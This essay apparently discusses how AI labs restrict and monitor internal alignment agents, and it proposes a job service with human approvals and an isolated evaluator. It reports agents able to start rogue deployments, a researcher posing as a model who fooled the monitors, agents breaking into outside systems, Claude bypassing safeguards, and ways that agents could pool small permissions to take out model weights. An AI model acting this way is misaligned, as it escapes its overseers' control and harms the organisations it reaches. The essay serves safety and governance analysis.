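METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but could not have kept one going if the company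 made a serious effort to shut it down.

A rogue deployment uses computing power that nobody has approved. If METR is right, agents at these companies could do more than the companies meant to allow. METR avoided comparing the companies, so its conclusion doesn't show which of them controlled its agents best. Each company could also redact information about itself or withdraw from the exercise without public notice.

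According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring varied in quality but caught many cases of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

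### What OpenAI and Anthropic took away

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July the company paused internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks, because the model failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after it began monitoring whole task histories and gave users more control.

Larger changes came after agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had made many of its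 changes in the spring, before the July incidents.

Both companies tightened network access again in October. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

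| Permission | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests, and sandboxes or automatic checks for the most autonomous internal agents |
| Network | No internet access in frontier training | Clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and internal evaluations have no live internet |
| Standing access | Fewer permanent privileges in research environments | Fewer human and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data |
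| Changing code | Not described | Automated review of infrastructure changes before they take effect |

Most alignment experiments could continue under these rules. Chen and colleagues' agents did not perform detectably worse without internet access, and a fine-tuning service can train a model without giving an agent standing access to its weights. Some evaluations do suffer, because testing how an agent behaves on the live web requires access to it. Anthropic has discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline.

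OpenAI also reports that the restrictions have brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and it isn't clear that the new barriers hold. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

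### A service that runs the jobs

A laboratory could go further and give its alignment agents almost no permissions of their own. The agents would submit jobs to a central service, which would run them. RSIGym already does this for research on open models. Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to centralised, isolated infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, though this may not involve such a service.

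For alignment research, it could work like this:

1. A person opens a project and sets its budget, its end date, and the models and data it may use.
2. An agent designs an experiment and submits the code or training data, with a short plan.
3. The service compares the request with the project's limits. If the job uses only open models, it runs at once in an isolated workspace.
4. If the job touches a frontier model, the service holds it until a person approves it.
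5. A separate evaluator tests the result and returns scores. The agent can't see the test questions or change the scoring code.
6. When the project ends, its permissions expire and the service locks or deletes any altered models.

Chen and colleagues' set-up was a small version of most of this. They consider such work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark determines whether a fix succeeds, so an agent can't get an error accepted by persuading a person. This protection depends on keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach and on people choosing a good benchmark.

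A reviewer could approve a series of frontier jobs in advance, limited to one checkpoint, one training method and a fixed number of attempts. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of Claude Sonnet 5's 50 or so attempts to improve Opus 4.8 would have taken about 17 hours, some of them in the middle of the night. Advance approval is reasonable when the agent only supplies data and the altered models stay in isolation. If the agent can also write new training code, a person or an automated system has to check each program.

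Frontier jobs will probably become more common. Anthropic plans more research on automating alignment training for production-grade models.

### Who pays for it

The costs fall on different groups, and published figures exist for only some of them.

| Cost | Who bears it | What the published figures suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Building and securing the service | Infrastructure and security engineers | Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
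| Monitoring the agents | Everyone who shares the laboratory's compute | About 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors |
| Approving frontier jobs | Senior researchers | No published figure |
| Writing tests and protecting the evaluator | Alignment researchers | No published figure |
| Methods that the service doesn't support | The alignment team | Limits on training methods cost one set of sycophancy runs most of their benefit |

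Anthropic's 150 engineers did far more than a job service would require, so that figure mainly shows how large such efforts can become. Monitoring adds little to the cost of small projects. Chen and colleagues' teams of five agents cost about $960 to run for 48 hours, and a 20% monitoring overhead would add about $190.

Monitoring can't replace approval for short jobs. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A half-hour training run could be over by then, while a six-day run would have barely started. A laboratory therefore has to isolate short jobs well enough that discovering a problem afterwards is acceptable.

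### How much human approval slows the work

Suppose people do a share h of a project, measured by the time it took before automation, and agents do the rest a times faster. The project then goes S times faster overall:

S = 1/(h + (1−h)/a)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With h = 0.2 and a = 10, the human part still takes 0.2 of the original time and the automated part takes 0.08, so S = 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the human part would still take 0.2, so S could never exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

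| Human share (h) | Speed-up with a = 10 | Speed-up with a = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Approval is only part of h, because people also choose the problem, decide what counts as success and interpret the results. To see the effect of approval alone, suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people still have to do 15 days of that work themselves. With a = 10, the agents finish the other 85 days of work in 8.5 days, for a total of 23.5. If approvals add 5 days, the total rises to 28.5 and the speed-up falls from about 4.3 to about 3.5.

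The same 5 days of approvals delay a project by a larger proportion as agents improve. With a = 100, the project would take about 16 days without approvals and 21 with them, nearly a third longer. If a laboratory keeps its approval rules unchanged while its agents get faster, researchers will press it to drop those rules.

The formula describes one project whose agents wait while people decide. A laboratory can give the agents other work in the meantime, and then its reviewers' total time limits how many projects it can run. If each project takes 20 days of human work and ten reviewers each work 200 days a year, they can handle 100 projects a year, however many agents the laboratory has.

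### Which work stays human

No one has measured h for alignment research, but it must vary widely between projects. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He didn't expect that within 18 months it would also take over turning vague worries about AI into precise questions. Deciding which research directions matter would probably be automated last.

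On this view, people do little of the slow work in a project like training sycophancy out of a small model, once they have chosen the benchmarks. They do most of it for threat models and safety assessments, so approvals hardly affect the pace there. Approvals slow down projects most when they are well specified but involve a frontier model, such as repairing a known fault in the next release.

AI can also help with the human part. Africa expects that using AI as a brainstorming partner might make people about twice as productive at formulating questions. If AI doubled the speed of all the human work in the example with h = 0.2 and a = 10, the speed-up would rise from 3.6 to about 5.6. That is more than the earlier ceiling of 5, which assumed people work no faster.

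However, reviewers under pressure make mistakes. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and the problems piled up. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Human approval of frontier jobs could fail in the same way if the service sends people hundreds of requests a day, so it would be safer to send only as many as they can read properly.

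### Capabilities work under a safety label

A capabilities team that wants quick approval or extra compute could describe its project as alignment research. The description might be partly true, since scores on some alignment benchmarks rise with general capability.

A job service limits the damage from mislabelled projects if it grants permissions according to what a job does. A team that relabels a scaffolding project as safety research still gets only a fixed budget and a named model, with no access to the main training code. The team gains some compute, but no permissions that it would have been refused if it had described the project honestly.

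Whether work is labelled safety or capabilities matters more when a company has promised scarce resources to safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has proposed that companies reserve a minimum share of their compute for transparent safety research. A company could meet such a target by counting some of its capabilities work as safety research. Transparency makes this harder, because outsiders who can see what the compute produced can dispute the label. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly recommends that companies publish information on how far they have automated their research and how they manage the risks. It would leave most of the technical disclosure voluntary, so a company with something to hide could choose not to publish it.

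### Fixes that also improve products

Even honest alignment research can make a model more useful. A coding model that stops cheating on its tests writes software that works, and customers will pay more for it. So speeding up alignment research might speed up capabilities too.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study what happens when a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In most of the versions he tested, the laboratory loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, because compute meant to reduce the danger then brings more capable systems closer.

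This is a serious concern about the pace of AI development. Giving agents more authority wouldn't help with it, but keeping them inside a job service might help a little. Chen and colleagues' evaluator rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable, and a laboratory could use the same kind of test to flag methods that clearly make a model more capable. A person would then decide whether agents should keep developing those methods. Detecting small changes would require much larger tests than the ones in that study.

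The company would still want to use a method that made its model both safer and better, and there seems to be no good reason it shouldn't. Commercial value also gives companies a reason to pay for alignment research. Protected funding is most needed for methods that reduce a danger without helping sales, or that make the product slightly worse, as all ten of Chen and colleagues' winning fixes did.

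### Small permissions that add up

A limit that is safe for one agent may not be safe for a thousand. Suppose a laboratory lets each agent take only 1 gigabyte of activations out of a secure system, so that no single agent could copy a model whose weights occupy 18 gigabytes. Eighteen agents together could still take out 18 gigabytes. Similarly, a thousand agents with budgets of $500 each can spend half a million dollars.

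A laboratory could apply each limit to a whole project, or to the whole laboratory, and have the agents share it. A central service can enforce a shared limit because every job passes through it. Monitoring also has to cover groups of jobs, because each step in a harmful plan could look innocent on its own. OpenAI's most thorough monitors already examine a full sequence of activity instead of one action at a time, but recognising a plan spread across many agents is harder than watching one agent's whole history.

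Centralising the permissions creates a new weakness, because anything that gained control of the service could use all of its permissions. Both companies have recently been removing shared internal services to reduce this kind of risk. A job service would be safer if it held no permanent access to frontier models and obtained a separate permission for each approved job, valid only until the job ended. OpenAI has applied a similar principle to its networks, designing them so that control of one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

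The evaluator should also be separate from the service. Otherwise an agent could use a single fault both to exceed its permissions and to report a good result.

### Restricting only the safety agents

Companies might accept careful rules for alignment agents while giving capabilities agents whatever they need to beat a competitor. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If that remains common, strict rules for safety work could slow the researchers trying to make capabilities work safe.

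In the approval example, this handicap would make an alignment project take 21% longer than a comparable capabilities project. If both need 15 days of human work and only the alignment project has to wait for approvals, the alignment project takes 28.5 days and the capabilities project takes 23.5. The difference would add up over a series of projects.

Most alignment projects would not need approval, because they run on open models. Waiting for approval would mainly slow work on the laboratory's own models, and the laboratory could remove much of that delay by reviewing safety requests first. It could also give alignment and capabilities agents the same permissions. That would probably restrict capabilities agents more, because their work more often depends on large runs and the main training code.

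The restrictions that followed the 2026 incidents covered capabilities work. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. As it rebuilt its research environments, it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new ones first. So a company can restrict capabilities research and favour safety research when it thinks the danger is great enough. But these emergency measures don't show that a company would accept such limits permanently while its competitors didn't.

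Outside rules might make the limits last. Fist and colleagues want governments to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 that would require developers to report periodically to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. A regulator that received such reports could ask why a developer gave capabilities agents permissions that safety agents didn't have.

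### Would companies use the agents for safety at all?

All of this assumes that companies want to put a lot of AI labour into alignment. A sceptical essay from 2025 points out that they already employ many human researchers who could do alignment research, but assign most of them to capabilities. It would be odd for a company to use AI researchers differently. The leading company will say it can't spare them for alignment because a rival is only a few months behind, and it can keep saying so as its systems become more dangerous. On this argument, permissions matter less than whether companies assign agents to alignment at all.

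One reply is that companies will change course once their systems are nearly dangerous. The essay argues that this is hard to believe of companies that are already reckless. Anthropic devotes a small share of its research compute to safety, which fits the general pattern.

A small share of research labour could still be enough for alignment. If a company keeps 5% of its research labour on alignment while AI multiplies the total by 100, alignment labour also grows a hundredfold. Whether that is enough depends on how fast alignment gets harder as models improve, which nobody knows.

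Anthropic's response to its security problems is some evidence that a laboratory can change its priorities quickly. In the spring of 2026, some of its researchers moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. But Anthropic had concluded that its own exposure was growing faster than its defences. The danger from a future misaligned model is less immediate and falls mostly on other people, so a company has weaker reasons to act on it.

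In Gan's model, a laboratory can also get extra compute for safety by taking it from customers instead of capabilities research, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. When he assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, his baseline plan for doing this early reduces it to 51%. When he assumes 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the plan comes within one percentage point of the best plan he tested that also cuts capabilities research. The percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they aren't estimates of how dangerous AI is. They do suggest that the need to keep up with rivals doesn't fully excuse a company for neglecting safety, though a company that competes for customers won't like this option much better than cutting capabilities research.

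### New models for safety researchers first

A company could also favour safety research by controlling when each team gets a new model. The ten-area forecast suggests using a new model only for safety research for its first month. If a company finished a model every four months, its capabilities researchers would spend a quarter of their time using the previous one.

Using a new model for alignment research right away would help most if it were much better at research than the old one. But nobody would yet know how it behaved over long tasks, a problem OpenAI had with its long-running model. A job service with small budgets would be a sensible place for a new model to start. Alignment researchers would get useful work from it and learn about its faults, while the service kept it away from the main training code.

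Delaying capabilities work by a month is expensive, and a company under pressure could shorten the delay or exempt some projects. The forecast also suggests that companies commit a fixed percentage of their compute to automated safety research, which is easier to audit than a rule about who uses a model first.

Outside safety researchers have asked for early access too, and OpenAI has begun to give it to a few. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, will study some unreleased models, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. In September, OpenAI's chief executive had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the arrangement much narrower than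 that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

The disagreement became public in December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). A job service would at least record what researchers asked for, who decided on each request, and how long the researchers waited.
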